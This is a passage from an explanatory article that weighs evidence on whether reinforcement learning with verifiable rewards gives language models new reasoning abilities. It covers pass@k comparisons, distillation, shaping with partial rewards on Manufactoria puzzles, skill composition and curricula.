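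A model that fails every attempt within such a limit may still be able to solve the problem. At 95 percent confidence, a model that fails 128 times on one problem could still have a success rate of up to 2.3 percent. After 1,024 failures, the rate could still be up to 0.3 percent. Training can make a behavior common even if it was previously too rare to observe, as with the rat's 20-gram lever presses.

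Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were for the base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log probability per token)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean less predictable text. For two AIME24 problems, 16 solutions from the trained model had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they looked like text that the base model tends to write.

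But an average over tokens can hide a crucial step. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering one token's probability from 1 to one in a million would raise perplexity by only 1.4 percent, yet the base model would need about a million attempts, on average, to produce that token at that point. The analysis also covers only two problems, so it is weak evidence that the base model could easily have produced every part of the trained model's solutions.

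In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, so it doesn't have to discover such steps by chance. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model had clearly higher pass@k at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, whereas the RLVR methods they tested did not. This makes sense because a teacher can supply text that the student would almost never write, while GRPO trains a model only on its own attempts.

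### Longer and broader training

The GRPO run in the first table lasted 450 steps and used only mathematics problems, so longer training on more varied tasks might produce different results. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight stages and about 16,000 GPU hours.

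The researchers used DAPO's higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling to slow the loss of entropy. They also penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy, but periodically replaced that copy with a recent version of the model. Without these resets, the penalty would have increasingly held the model near its starting point.

Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model often ignored the instruction on how to mark its final answer. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing skills or background knowledge. The scores are averages over attempts, so they do not show whether the model could solve problems it had failed in many attempts before training.

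Several of the same researchers make a stronger claim in a related paper, *ProRL*. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite it as showing that training expanded what the model could do on puzzles that arrange letters in two dimensions, where the original model did poorly. But Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also reported losses in pass@k. They cite another study in which training improved pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent coding problems. DARLING, the reward for variety described earlier, also raised pass@128 well above the base model's. The pattern Yue and colleagues found is therefore common but not universal.

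### Problems the model had never solved

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems it previously failed every time. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by colored patterns. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the model had to write a program that accepted a tape only if it contained a given pattern of colors, such as GGRBB.

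Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at 100 test puzzles (128 per puzzle), so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,300. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt failed.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. The partial reward probably favored programs that passed some tests without solving the problem. For example, a program that rejected every tape would pass half the tests if half the tapes lacked the pattern.

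The researchers then continued training a model from this first phase, rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of its programs passed. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles. Each step included 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.5 percent would have provided about four correct programs per step to learn from.

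This closely resembles shaping. The partial reward strengthened approximations until a few complete solutions appeared, and the stricter reward then made those solutions common. Sun and colleagues report similar jumps with other models and types of problem.

It is less clear how new the underlying method was. Sun and colleagues compare the game's logic to finite-state automata, simple machines that computer scientists often use to find patterns in text. The model had probably encountered such automata during pretraining and may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. In the terms used for animal behavior, that would be a new combination rather than an unprecedented form.

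### Combining learned skills

Experiments on combining skills ask whether a model can use separately trained abilities together, as Epstein's pigeons did with the box and the banana.

In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could reach 40 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and use tree shapes they had not trained on. They learned balanced trees, such as the one above, before deep and lopsided ones. They still had trouble when most of the calculation was in the right-hand branch, as in 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)).

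*OMEGA* (2025) reports less success. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised its accuracy on them above 69 percent, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills. Some drop is expected, because a model with 69 percent accuracy on each of two independent steps would complete both only 48 percent of the time. When problems required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

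Sun and colleagues found a similar limit with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model separately on rotating containers and rotating objects, then tested it on problems in which both rotated. Reinforcement learning helped with these combinations, but the model still struggled with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that repeats exactly the same path.

Worked examples may make it easier for a model to combine skills it already has. Lifan Yuan and colleagues designed a task in which a model applies several known functions to a string of letters, one inside another. If the first function doubles the first letter and the second reverses the string, "cat" becomes "ccat" and then "tacc". *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 functions from this task. It first trains a model on worked solutions that combine functions, then rewards the model only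 for the correct final string. Reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on combinations of different depths. However, the model had already seen how to combine functions, so the experiment does not show that reward taught it to do so from scratch.

### Easier problems as successive approximations

A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder. Suppose a hard problem has five steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.2. It would solve the whole problem about once in 3,100 attempts, so about one in 390 groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer. But on one-step problems, 83 percent of groups would contain both right and wrong answers.

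If practice on one-step problems raised the probability of each step to 0.8, and this improvement carried over to the five-step problem, the model would solve that problem 33 percent of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts would rise from 8 percent to almost 100 percent. The model would have gained a full solution it rarely produced before, even though it could already perform every step. The easier problems serve the same purpose as the lower force requirements did for the rat.

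Cai and colleagues tested a curriculum that combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's worked solutions. They first gave each model 256 attempts per problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They then trained the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems that had taken it more than 32 attempts or remained unsolved. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on a range of problems, including enough that it could sometimes solve. They repeated all three stages twice, measuring difficulty again each time.

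Across five models, training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR slightly lowered it. Before training, the five models together had 538 unsolved cases, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

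Luck could account for some of these changes. A model that solves a problem on average once in 256 attempts will fail to solve it in 37 percent of tests of 256 attempts, so the original models would probably have solved some of the 538 in a second set of attempts. But luck alone would not easily produce six times as many gains as losses.

Some of the original scores also seem too low to reflect what the models could do. One of the five models, which Wen and colleagues had used to judge competition solutions, solved only 16.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts in Cai and colleagues' test. It solved 78.2 percent of MATH500, well below the 94.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The testing conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered its scores. If so, training could have improved scores partly by teaching models to finish their answers under those conditions.

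The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reward. Cai and colleagues compared the full curriculum with the original models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with the teacher's worked solutions alone or with a curriculum without a teacher. The models may have learned the new methods from the worked solutions, and GRPO may only have made them more reliable. Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment is better evidence for what shaping by reward can do, because the model received partial credit instead of demonstrations.

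### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, largely because RLVR is expensive. Frontier models had solved open mathematical problems by autumn 2026, but their developers have not disclosed enough about the training for outside researchers to tell what part reinforcement learning played. Those researchers also cannot repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison of coverage before and after training on these models, because they do not have access to the versions from before reinforcement learning.
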